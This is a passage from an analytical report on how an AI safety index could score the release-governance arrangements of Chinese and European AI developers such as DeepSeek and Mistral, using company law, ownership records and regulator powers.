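The tests already account for much of this, since an arrangement that a court will enforce scores higher on durability and often on authority. Legal form is also a less reliable sign of binding force than the objection assumes, as xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation showed. Companies can adopt a practice on paper without carrying it out, which researchers call decoupling. *Convergence of Corporate Governance*, a review of research on whether national systems are becoming more alike, treats decoupling as a reason to look past formal adoption.

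But the objection holds for functions that are promises to outsiders. A mission lock is meant to be something investors, staff and the public can rely on years ahead. They cannot rely on an informal understanding they have never seen, however well it works now. For such functions, a scorer should give no more than level 2 to any arrangement that no outsider could verify or enforce. Informal power can be enough for a function such as delaying a dangerous release next week.

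The most practical objection is that raters do not know enough. Michaels observes that non-lawyers often lack the expertise in comparative law needed to spot functional equivalents. He cites the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which ranked countries by how their laws treated businesses. For a long time, the groups that produced them employed economists but no lawyers. In the early reports, the Bank suggested that one way of regulating often suits every country, and its rankings gave the impression that some legal systems were better overall, when they were better only on the factors it measured.

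Literal scoring requires less knowledge only because it doesn't examine who can stop a company's releases. A grader who gives DeepSeek zero for lacking a risk committee still makes a claim about this, without having checked. To apply the six tests, a grader needs the charter, the shareholder register, the rules for appointing and removing a few people, and the terms on which those people receive test results. This is much less than a general understanding of Chinese or French law, and a local company lawyer can find much of it. Graders can also ask each company to nominate its own substitute and supply the documents, which shifts part of the work to the company, since it already has the information.

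For the *AI Safety Index*, the exercise comes to 36 judgements per edition, one for each company on each governance criterion. An organisation that already convenes an expert panel can manage that. Local lawyers will help least with evidence of use, because companies seldom announce that a committee delayed a model. Where the press cannot report freely on such disputes, even a well-informed local may never hear of one.

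## Who controls a Chinese AI company, and how to score it

The label "for-profit company" doesn't show whether a Chinese developer has a founder with nearly all the votes, a Communist Party organisation, a state fund, an offshore parent or a regulator that has to clear the product. Their powers come from different documents, and a company may have all five or only one or two. A scorer has to establish which exist at the company before asking whether any could hold back a model.

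### Directors, supervisors and employees

The basic statute is the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024. It applies to the two kinds of company that can be established in mainland China. A limited liability company, such as DeepSeek's operating company in Hangzhou, has at most 50 shareholders. A joint stock company can have many more and can list its shares, as Z.ai has done in Hong Kong.

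In both limited liability and joint stock companies, shareholders elect most or all of the directors, and the board appoints the general manager. A separate board of supervisors used to be standard. Supervisors inspect the accounts, check whether directors and managers obey the law, and can propose their dismissal, but do not run the company. Under the 2023 revision of the Company Law, a company can replace them with an audit committee of directors that takes over their powers. In a joint stock company, more than half of this committee's members must hold no other post in the company and have no ties that could affect their judgement. A small limited liability company can have a single director and, if all the shareholders agree, no supervisor.

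An audit committee or a supervisor is a reasonable candidate for the person or body that can delay a release. But by default they oversee finances and legal compliance, so they fail the mandate test unless the articles of association (the Chinese counterpart of a charter) add harm from models to their duties.

A company with 300 or more employees must also have a director whom the employees elect, unless employees already sit on its board of supervisors. This director sees the board's papers and has a vote, which is more than staff get at most American developers, but it is only one vote, and the director may work for the executives whose decision is in question. Under Article 17, the company must also hear the opinions of the union and the employees before it decides major questions about the business, though it does not have to follow them.

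Article 20 is more relevant to the structure criterion because it requires every company to "take into full consideration" the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, as well as the environment and other public interests. Someone applying the criterion literally would give a Chinese company no credit for this duty, although it resembles the one a Delaware company takes on when it becomes a public benefit corporation, and the Chinese company's shareholders cannot vote to drop it. The duty is still a weak mission lock, because Article 20 gives nobody a right to sue and directors can fully consider an interest and then decide against it.

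The Company Law also makes ownership fairly easy to check. A limited liability company must use a free national registry to publish its shareholders' names, the capital each has promised and paid, and any later changes. For a joint stock company, the registry covers only the founding shareholders, so a scorer needs other documents to identify later investors.

### What party committees do

Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies, both private and state-owned, to provide the "necessary conditions" for a Party organisation set up under the Party's constitution, but it gives the organisation no part in business decisions. Under Article 170, the Party organisation in a company in which the state has invested as owner exercises leadership, and studies and discusses major business matters. The Party's constitution makes a similar distinction. In private companies, its organisations are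 supposed to guide and supervise compliance with the law, lead the union and promote the company's healthy development.

In 2015 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, began a campaign to write the Party's role into the articles of association of state-owned companies. The agency that holds the central government's companies issued model clauses in 2017. To measure the response, Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018. They confirmed each amendment by hand and recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted.

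1,046 companies had amended their articles, including almost 6% of the private companies, to which the policy did not apply. About 10% of the state-owned companies had not amended theirs, although the policy required them to. The table shows the share of the 1,046 companies that had each clause.

| Clause in the articles | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
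| The company pays for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also the party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Nearly every adopter recorded that a committee existed, but far fewer gave it a role in decisions. Only 53 private companies required their boards to consult the committee, which is 36.6% of private adopters and about 2% of all private companies in the sample. Private companies were more likely to adopt clauses if a director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that these companies were mainly signalling loyalty.

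In late 2019 the central authorities called on private companies to set up Party committees too. By the end of 2022, nearly 37% of listed private companies had written a committee into their articles, but fewer than 5% had adopted the more intrusive clauses on the committee's powers, according to an update published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

Lin and Milhaupt describe the strongest consultation clauses as effectively placing the Party's decision rights above the board's. A scorer can therefore accept that a party committee has authority in a state-owned company with such a clause. Shareholders have occasionally resisted. In January 2017, Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed for its amendment, though it passed almost unanimously that May.

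The study records what companies wrote in their articles, so it cannot show whether a committee ever changed a decision. Its sample included none of the developers in this section, so its percentages are a poor guide to any one of them. The only safe way to score a private developer is to read its articles. If they are not available, the score for the committee's powers is "not known", however many Party members work at the company.

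### State funds and special management shares

A state fund that buys shares in a developer gets the same rights as any other holder of those shares, unless a contract or the developer's articles of association give it more. Its stake may understate the state's influence, because several state-backed investors can own shares in the same company. Lin and Puchniak argue in *Institutional Investors in China* that legal scholars have largely overlooked the Party's role as direct and indirect controller of such investors. A scorer should therefore add up the stakes of state funds, telecoms companies, insurers and brokers. The total is an upper limit on their voting power, since they may not act together and some of the stakes may carry no votes.

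Through a special management share, the state buys a very small stake in a company, often about 1%, that comes with a board seat or a veto. In 2020, for example, a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took 1% of the social network Weibo's main operating company in mainland China. The investor could appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content.

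These shares are usually in a mainland subsidiary that holds the licences, so they don't appear in the parent's list of shareholders. In January 2023, for example, a CAC-linked investor took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business. That stake isn't evidence of who controls Alibaba's AI models, which another part of the group develops. To find such a share at an AI developer, a scorer has to look up each mainland subsidiary in the registry. The scorer then has to find out what rights come with the stake, because a small holding doesn't establish control by itself.

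### Offshore parents and the Hong Kong rules

Many Chinese technology companies have a parent in the Cayman Islands. In industries that China closes or restricts to foreign investors, the parent often controls the mainland operating company through contracts with the Chinese citizens who own it. Cayman law determines the duties of the parent's directors, while China's Company Law applies to the mainland companies. The founder can keep control at either level, so a scorer needs documents for both.

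A listing in Hong Kong makes the upper level much more visible. The company must publish a prospectus describing its directors, large shareholders and share classes, and then keep its articles of association on the exchange's website. Anyone with 5% of the voting shares must disclose the stake. At least three directors, and at least a third of the board, must be independent. The exchange classes anyone with 30% of the votes as a controlling shareholder, but 30% may not be enough to choose the board alone, so a scorer shouldn't rely on that label to decide whether someone can.

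Some founders hold shares with extra votes. Hong Kong permits up to ten votes per share, but the extra votes do not count when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director or amend the articles. This rule is valuable for the independence test because a founder who wins every ordinary vote may still be unable to replace an independent director. Delaware has no such rule. Hong Kong also requires companies with these shares to have a corporate governance committee of independent directors, though the committee's task is to protect the other shareholders.

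A scorer can find Party clauses in the articles of association of a company listed in Hong Kong by searching the Chinese text for the character 党, "Party". For companies listed in the United States, Milhaupt and Lin wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission asking it to require disclosure of every provision that mentions the Party or an internal party committee. The rule the Commission adopted in 2021 covers only foreign companies whose auditors American inspectors could not examine. It requires them to name any Party officials on their boards and reproduce any text from the Party's charter that appears in their articles.

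### DeepSeek: founder control with state money

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026, when it raised money in two rounds. The state took part in both. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) gives the ownership that the company registered on 17 November 2026, after the second round.

| Shareholder | Stake | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | Partnership, the largest shareholder |
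| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Founder |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.27% | Partnership for investors in the second round |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.04% | Partnership for investors in the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | State fund, a direct shareholder |

Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two thirds needed to amend a Chinese company's articles. His share of the votes is probably higher, because the 31 outside investors in the second round are partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, and Liang owns 99% of the company that manages this partnership. The investors have a claim on the profits, but Liang's company decides how the partnership votes. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had already described the first round,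 which Liang led himself, as strengthening his hold.

State-backed investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The national AI fund put a billion yuan into each round. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities each put between 2 and 8 billion yuan into the second. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after the second round at about 615.5 billion yuan. At that price, the state money from both rounds bought slightly under 5% of the company.

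Nearly all of this 5% is in the partnership that Liang's company manages. China Mobile, for instance, indirectly holds about 1.3% of DeepSeek, more than three times the national fund's interest, but it isn't a shareholder of DeepSeek and has no vote. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, and they received little information about the company.

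The national fund's position is different because it holds its shares directly. Any shareholder in a limited liability company can inspect the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the board's resolutions. The fund could learn that the board had discussed a model, but it has no right as a shareholder to see the test results. Its 0.39% stake is too small to block anything by voting. A stake this small can look like a special management share, but the ownership records show neither a board seat nor a veto, so a scorer should enter "not known" for special rights and give no credit for them.

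### Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that the *AI Safety Index* does not grade. Their structures have little in common. Z.ai is a mainland joint stock company, so the Company Law applies to the listed company itself. In 2025 alone, investment companies belonging to local authorities in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai invested in it. None of them controls the company, and their interests may differ, since each city wants it to build up business locally. A scorer should check the prospectus for any right to nominate a director and the articles of association for any clause about the Party.

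The Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure at Z.ai in July 2026 and advised the company to publish one. Z.ai's prospectus had named its directors and large shareholders six months earlier, although the Institute was presumably thinking of safety governance, which a prospectus hardly covers.

MiniMax has a Cayman parent, and its founders hold shares with extra votes. Its large early backers included Alibaba, Tencent and the games company miHoYo. Hong Kong's rule on independent directors could justify a higher score than the founders' voting power suggests, but only if those directors are responsible for model risk as well as for protecting investors.

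Alibaba Cloud's listed parent is also a Cayman company, and nobody owns enough of it to choose its board. The Alibaba Partnership, a body of senior managers, has the right to nominate a majority of the directors, and shareholders can change this right only with 95% of the votes cast. The Partnership scores at least as well on durability as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also selects most of a board. But it fails on independence, because its members are largely the managers a board should oversee. A scorer who checks only for "a separate body that appoints directors" could easily miss this difference.

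Alibaba has had a party committee since 2008. That fact alone neither raises nor lowers the company's score for governance of its Qwen models. To score the committee, a scorer would need a document that sets out what the committee may decide.

### The regulator's power to refuse a service

Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, the company needs the regulators' clearance before a full launch. The CAC and the market regulator are mainly responsible for enforcing China's AI rules, according to Ma, Gon and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*.

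This power has affected launches. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the whole public only at the end of August, after the regulator cleared it. The regulator's review is narrower than a safety index, and a company can pass it without testing whether its model helps somebody build a weapon. The technical standard that companies use for the assessment covers 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services.

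The power also has gaps. The 2023 rules do not apply to a company's research or its internal use of a model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many models (the files needed to run them). Anyone can download these files, and nobody can recall them afterwards, so clearing a chatbot in China does little to control copies abroad.

Companies also push back on what regulators propose. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, a newsletter issue by the political scientist Jeff Ding, describes how drafts change under pressure. In April 2023 the government proposed requiring developers to ensure that their training data were true and accurate, but the final rules required only effective measures to improve the data. A later security standard dropped its planned blacklist of data sources. Ding complains that observers who have read one article about party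 committees treat the question of corporate resistance as settled. However, success in softening drafts does not show that companies can ignore a final rule, so it is weak evidence against the regulator's authority over a particular launch.

### Putting the state's powers through the six tests

The table shows how the strongest documented version of each arrangement does on the six tests. These versions are a state-owned company whose board must consult the party committee, and a special management share that carries a board seat and a content veto. A private company's party committee without a consultation clause would do worse on the authority test.

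| Test | Party committee | State investor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Probably, over decisions the board must bring to it | Only over matters its veto covers | Yes, over public services in mainland China |
| Independence | Yes, unless an executive is its secretary | Yes: the state appoints the director | Yes |
| Mandate | Not shown: Party leadership and major business matters | Mostly content | Broad in law, mostly content in the required tests |
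| Information | Not known | Board papers; test results not known | Receives content assessments, not tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Durability | Yes: executives cannot remove it | Yes: the company cannot cancel the stake alone | Yes |
| Evidence of use | Rarely public | Rarely public | Delays are public, refusals are not |
| Level | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three score well on durability. Executives at OpenAI or Anthropic might hope to change the structure above them with investors' help, but no chief executive in Beijing can abolish the CAC. The regulator, at least, also has stronger authority than overseers in many Western arrangements. The low scores are for mandate and information. A committee responsible for political leadership may act against a chatbot that insults the leadership but not against one that helps with a cyberattack.

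The regulator's level depends on the type of harm. For illegal or discriminatory content, it would reach at least level 3. For catastrophic misuse or loss of control, it has a general responsibility for public safety but does not routinely receive the relevant results, so it is at level 1. An index that covers both kinds of harm should report a separate level for each, because an average would be inaccurate for both.

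State bodies pass the independence test because they do not answer to a developer's executives, but the state may want fast progress in AI as much as the executives do. It now also has an investment in DeepSeek that would lose value if a regulator held up an important model. This does not prove that regulators would give way, and the American government has similar conflicts of interest when it buys from developers. But a scorer should note the conflict beside the "yes" and look harder for evidence that regulators have used their powers.

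### Two opposite mistakes

A Party committee in a company should earn credit for overseeing model safety only if it has written responsibility for harm from models and access to the test results. The committee's presence, the Party's power and the government's stated concern about AI risk are not enough to show that it does this work. In Lin and Milhaupt's data, most private companies that wrote a Party committee into their articles did not require the board to consult it. Where consultation was compulsory, the clause covered major business decisions in general.

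The same reasoning applies to the bodies and posts that Chinese rules require for other purposes, such as ethics review committees and statutory security officers. Their existence gives a scorer a reason to investigate further.

The opposite mistake is to treat a Party presence as the absence of governance, and to ignore a company's board and articles on the assumption that the state directs every Chinese company. This would be badly wrong at DeepSeek, where the founder controls the votes. It would also hide important differences, such as that between MiniMax, which has independent directors, and a small company with a single director. In a state-owned company, a Party committee that the board has to consult may be the only body able to overrule the chief executive. A critic may object to the Party's politics and still recognise that the committee can block decisions.

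Each mistake replaces a fact about one company with a belief about China. Scorers can check for these mistakes by imagining the same arrangement without the word "Party". If the law required a French company to accommodate an internal association, and that association had no documented say in product launches, nobody would score it as a risk committee or deduct points for it.

### Score descriptions, with DeepSeek as the example

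The levels below score the same function as the previous section, holding back a release, on the same scale. They describe the evidence a scorer is likely to find at a Chinese developer.

| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 0, none | The founder or managers decide alone. Any party organisation, state investor or supervisor has no documented responsibility for harm from models. |
| 1, weak | A regulator or internal body has that responsibility, but it does not see the relevant tests or cannot stop the release. |
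| 2, moderate | An audit committee, director or party committee has the responsibility, the test results and the power to stop a release, but the founder can replace its members or abolish it. |
| 3, substantial | As level 2, but the founder can do neither alone. An example is a committee of independent directors in Hong Kong with a written remit for model risk. |
| 4, strong | As level 3, with a dated record of a release that the body stopped, delayed or changed against the executives' wishes. |

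**DeepSeek.** Liang can presumably stop any release, but he runs the company, so he is the person this function should check. The investors in the two partnerships have no votes of their own in DeepSeek. The national AI fund has a vote too small to matter and no documented veto. Until a scorer has seen DeepSeek's articles and list of officers, it is "not known" whether the company has an audit committee, an elected employee director or a party committee with a say in decisions.

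That leaves the regulator, which can refuse to allow a public chatbot and has a general responsibility for safety, but the assessment does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek therefore scores 1 for severe harms, which is slightly generous because the company publishes its weights. It scores 0 in an index that credits only what companies do beyond their legal duties.

DeepSeek does poorly on the functional score, as it did in the *AI Safety Index*, which gave it an F for the whole governance domain. Its functional score would rise to 2 if its articles of association contained a clause giving an independent director or a committee the test results and a veto over releases. Liang appears to have the votes to amend the articles, so level 3 would also require that he could not remove the clause without somebody else's consent. DeepSeek has to file its articles with the company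 registry, and although the public website does not display them, a Chinese lawyer may be able to obtain a copy.

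## Mission locks and board oversight in European AI companies

A French simplified joint-stock company (société par actions simplifiée, or SAS), the usual form for a French startup, needs only a president, whereas Chinese law requires even the smallest company to have at least one director. Shareholders of an SAS must vote on a few matters, including the annual accounts, new shares, mergers and dissolution. The founders and their investors settle nearly everything else in the articles of association, including who can dismiss the president, whether a committee supervises the president, what that committee may decide, and how many votes each share carries. Someone looking for an SAS's board may therefore find none, even if somebody has firm control over the chief executive.

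Mistral Compute 9, a subsidiary of the French developer Mistral, has no board and shows how little its legal form requires. BODACC's *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), a notice in France's official bulletin of company announcements, records the subsidiary's creation with one shareholder, one euro of capital and one officer, its president Arthur Mensch. A later notice, BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026), records that another company, Mistral Compute Holding, has replaced him as president.

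Germany's private limited company, the GmbH, is similar. Its shareholders appoint the managing directors and can give them binding instructions, and it needs no supervisory board until it has more than 500 employees.

Investors in a French SAS protect themselves through a shareholders' agreement, which usually lists decisions that the president can't take without their consent, such as the budget, large loans, new shares or a sale of the business. American investors negotiate similar vetoes, but a Delaware corporation also has a board with its own powers. In an SAS, the vetoes may be the only outside check on the founders. The agreement is confidential, so the vetoes are hard for outsiders to see, although anyone can download the company's articles from the French company register.

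### What is public about Mistral

Mistral AI's *Legal Notice* identifies the company as an SAS with capital of 15,000 euros and registration number 952 418 325. Mensch is chief executive, and the other two founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, run science and technology. Each founder held at least 8% of the company in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral's Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025).

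A year later the company raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of 21.3 billion, so the new investors got about 14% of it. If the founders neither bought nor sold shares, their combined minimum stake fell from 24% to about 21%. Their share of the votes may differ, since an SAS can attach extra votes to some shares. A scorer who hasn't read the company's articles can only answer "not known" to whether the founders are a controlling shareholder.

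Sources also conflict on the seats held by Mistral's investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral for about 11% of the shares (ASML, 2025). The Decoder, a trade publication, reported that ASML would sit on Mistral's board. ASML's announcement instead describes a seat on a Strategic Committee, held by its chief financial officer, with "an advisory role" in strategy and technology decisions. After the 2026 funding round, Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) reported that European investors held two thirds of the capital and three quarters of the votes on the board of directors.

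A purely advisory body would have little reason to count votes. Perhaps the committee votes on a few listed decisions and advises on the rest, which is common in French startups, or journalists are using "board" loosely. The articles of association should show which decisions, if any, need the committee's approval. The European share of the votes doesn't show whether the committee passes the independence test, because the founders are also European.

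Mistral AI's announcement of its 2026 funding round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, names more than twenty investors, led by Samsung, but mentions no board seats, vetoes or rights over safety. At least four of the investors have public backing: Bpifrance (the French public investment bank), Belfius (a Belgian state-owned bank), the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched. A scorer who checks whether a Chinese state fund's stake carries special rights should check these four investors' stakes too.

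Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry more about Mistral's purpose than its governance. When a deputy asked whether Americans could buy the company, he testified under oath in May 2026 that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the capital, and that the mission was to stay independent, eventually list on a stock exchange and provide an alternative (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The French government can also refuse a non-European buyer, because AI is on its list of critical technologies. All this may keep Mistral European, but none of it would stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

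An SAS can't list its shares on a regulated market, so Mistral would have to convert before going public, most likely into a société anonyme (SA), which must have a board. The French code for listed companies recommends that half the directors be independent, or a third if there is a controlling shareholder. A scorer who applied the criteria literally would then raise Mistral's grade even if the company still made release decisions the same way.

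### European mission locks and who enforces them

Since 2019, any company in France can become a société à mission, the French counterpart to the public benefit corporation, by writing a purpose and specific social or environmental objectives into its articles. It must also set up a mission committee that is separate from its governing bodies and includes at least one employee. The committee can demand any document it needs and reports to shareholders every year. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee. At least every two years, with more time for small companies, an accredited outside body checks whether the company is meeting its objectives, and the company must publish the body's opinion.

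If the opinion is negative, or the company breaks the conditions, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it stop calling itself a société à mission. That is the only penalty specific to the status. Shareholders or injured outsiders might also sue managers for breaching the articles, though such claims are largely untested.

The food group Danone adopted the status in June 2020 with more than 99% of the votes. Nine months later, under pressure from investors unhappy with the company's results, the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the status. Danone kept it, but its mission committee had no say in who ran the company.

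The status is easy to check because France's public business register, Sirene, has a yes-or-no field for it. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025) shows this field in the entry for a performing-arts association in La Rochelle. The association shares the name Mistral with the AI company, so scorers should search by registration number.

Steward ownership, which is best established in Germany, separates voting rights from rights to profits. People who work in the company or are close to it hold the votes, and they can't sell the company for private gain. To make this permanent, the owners give an outside foundation a share with about 1% of the votes and a veto over a sale or a change to the key articles of association. Ecosia, a search engine company in Berlin, did this in 2018 with the Purpose Foundation. The foundation has a standing reason to monitor the company and can go to court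 if the owners ignore its veto. However, the veto covers only ownership and profits, so the foundation has no say over products unless somebody extends its powers.

Danish foundations go further, because a foundation that owns a company has no owners of its own. The Danish Business Authority supervises them, can remove board members who seriously neglect their duties, and must approve changes to the charter. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but little more than a quarter of the shares. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to replace its members, and seven directors left, including the chair. This is better evidence of authority than any American AI developer's trust or foundation has produced. But the dispute was about business performance, and the Foundation's purposes include giving the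 company a stable basis. An AI developer with the same structure could have an equally powerful owner that wanted faster releases.

German law has no ready-made mission lock for small companies. Law professors have published several drafts of a legal form with locked assets, under which a company's members could never take out its profits or accumulated value. The 2025 coalition agreement promised a new legal form of this kind. A proposal earns no points, but a company may already have created a similar lock with a veto share.

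| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who verifies | How the purpose can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public benefit corporation | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Nobody outside is required to | Normally by a majority of the voting stock |
| Société à mission | Prosecutor or any interested person, but only to remove the label | Mission committee and an outside body | By amending the articles: two thirds of votes in an SA, whatever the articles require in an SAS |
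| Steward ownership with a veto share | The holder of the veto share | The holder, if it chooses to | Only with the holder's consent |
| Danish foundation | The foundation's board and the Danish Business Authority | An auditor and the Authority | Only with official approval |
| German locked-asset company (proposed) | Depends on the final law | An outside supervisory association, in the 2024 draft | Not at all: the drafts make the asset lock permanent |

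The société à mission is better than the public benefit corporation on verification but little better on removal, where a veto share and a Danish foundation are much better. The structures in the last three rows mostly lock in ownership or the use of profits, so a scorer should give them credit only for that. An owner who can't take out profits has less reason to rush a release, but the company may still want prestige, a lead over rivals, or revenue to pay for computing power.

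Founders will object that these structures scare off investors, whom a developer that needs billions can't do without. This objection is serious for the German asset lock, since ordinary venture capital depends on selling shares for more than they cost. It is weaker for the other structures. Novo Nordisk has public shareholders, who receive most of the dividends but have few of the votes. Becoming a société à mission places no burden on investors unless the company sets itself demanding objectives.

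### Employees on boards and in works councils

European employees often have rights inside the company that American criteria don't cover. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board once a company has more than 500 employees in the country, and half once it has more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair, who has a second vote to break a tie. The threshold for employee board representation is 35 employees in Denmark and 25 in Sweden.

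A German supervisory board has to decide which kinds of transaction need its consent. It could include the release of a highly capable model, which would give employee representatives a say in the decision. Many growing companies avoid employee seats by converting to a European company, or SE, before they reach 500 employees. An SE usually keeps the level of employee representation it had at conversion, however large it becomes.

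Works councils, which employees elect to represent them to management, have a much lower size threshold. German employees can form one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to initiate the process themselves. The employer has to inform the council about plans that affect work and needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an expert when it assesses the use of AI at work, although the council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost. In companies with more than 100 employees, the council also appoints an economic committee, which receives information about the business.

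In France, an employer must organise elections to a social and economic committee once it has had at least 11 employees for a year. At 50 employees, the committee gains the right to be consulted on strategy and new technology and to use outside experts. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before the committee had finished its consultation.

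The committee's alert rights matter more for a safety index. One covers serious and imminent danger to workers, and another covers worrying facts about the company's finances. A third extends to harm outside the company. A committee member who finds that the company's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment must alert the employer, who must examine the matter with that member. This right exists alongside the EU's whistleblower rules, and nobody appears to have tested whether it covers an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen.

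The table shows the rules a startup would face if all its staff worked at one site in the country concerned and it had stayed at that size long enough to be covered.

| Rule | 50 employees | 300 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works council, if staff elect one | 3 members | 9 members | 13 members |
| German economic committee | No | Yes | Yes |
| German supervisory board seats | None | None | One third |
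| French committee with consultation and alert rights | Yes | Yes, with a health and safety commission | Yes, with a health and safety commission |
| French employee directors | None | None | One or two in an SA, none in an SAS |

Mistral AI says it had its first employee in June 2023 and its hundredth in September 2024, and Mensch told deputies in May 2026 that it had 1,000. If at least half of the first hundred worked in France, the company should by now have a staff committee with full rights. As an SAS, it doesn't have to give employees board seats, but French law does require its articles to name the body whose meetings the committee's delegates attend. Scorers therefore have another reason to read the articles.

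Employee representatives won't necessarily favour caution. OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 to bring the chief executive back, and employees with shares or options gain from a successful launch. Representation does add somebody who sees internal papers and whom management can't easily dismiss.

### The six tests for a mission committee and a works council

The table applies the tests for holding back a release to both bodies. It assumes a société à mission whose objectives include preventing serious harm from its models, and a German works council with its ordinary legal powers.

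| Test | French mission committee | German works council |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | No: it can only report | Not over releases, only over some workplace technology |
| Independence | Depends on who appoints it under the articles | Yes: employees elect it, and the law protects members from dismissal |
| Mandate | Yes, because of the objective in the articles | No: its task is to protect employees |
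| Information | Yes: it can demand documents about the objective | Good on plans affecting staff, no clear right to models' test results |
| Durability | Depends on whether the founders can amend the articles alone | Yes: the employer can't dissolve it |
| Evidence of use | Published opinions may show some | Yes for workplace technology, not shown for releases |
| Level | 1 | 0 |

The mission committee would be at level 0 if the company's objectives covered only its carbon emissions, for example, so the status alone deserves no credit for this function. The works council is durable and often well informed, but its level is low because the law gives it no responsibility for the public. A French committee could reach level 1 if its public health alert turned out to cover models. An employer could also agree to extend either body's remit, and the works council would then have protections that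 a new safety committee lacks.

### Scoring Mistral without a board committee

Mistral came last in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* with 0.33 overall and an F for governance. The Future of Life Institute advised it to publish a full safety framework and its governance structure. Mistral scores zero on the literal criterion because it has published nothing about a board risk committee.

The Strategic Committee is the obvious candidate for credit on the functional scale. ASML described its role there as advising on strategy and technology and did not mention harm from models. It is "not known" whether the committee can stop anything or sees test results. Mensch also told the deputies that a team works on security and safety, mainly while discussing insecure code and systems that take irreversible actions. His statement isn't enough for level 1 without a document that sets out the team's remit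 and powers. Mistral's own arrangements therefore get a provisional 0.

DeepSeek received credit for its regulator, so Mistral should too. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. But it doesn't approve models before release, and Mistral, like DeepSeek, publishes the weights of many of its models. Once the weights are public, withdrawal comes too late, so level 1 is fair for those models. For a model that runs only on Mistral's servers and falls under the Act's rules on systemic risk, the Commission's oversight could reach level 3. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU would get the same credit, so it is of little use for distinguishing Mistral from the others. The Commission also launched a fund that now owns part of Mistral, and this conflict of interest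 should be noted, as should the Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek.

For models with published weights, Mistral thus scores 1 with the regulator and 0 without it, the same as DeepSeek. The score could be higher if Mistral's articles give the Strategic Committee a veto over releases and access to test results.

### What a small company could document cheaply

A startup with 50 employees can do well on this function without a board committee. Mensch complained to the deputies that European rules already required a compliance team of five. The arrangements below need a few pages of text and, in one case, a modest contract.

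The first is a named person who can stop a release. A workable clause could read, "No model above the stated risk threshold may be released while the safety lead objects in writing, unless the strategic committee overrules the objection and records its reasons." The document should also give the safety lead the test results a fixed number of days before launch. The arrangement gets level 2 if the president can dismiss the safety lead at will, and level 3 if both dismissing the safety lead and changing the clause require the consent of a committee that the founders don't control. An SAS can put all of this in its articles.

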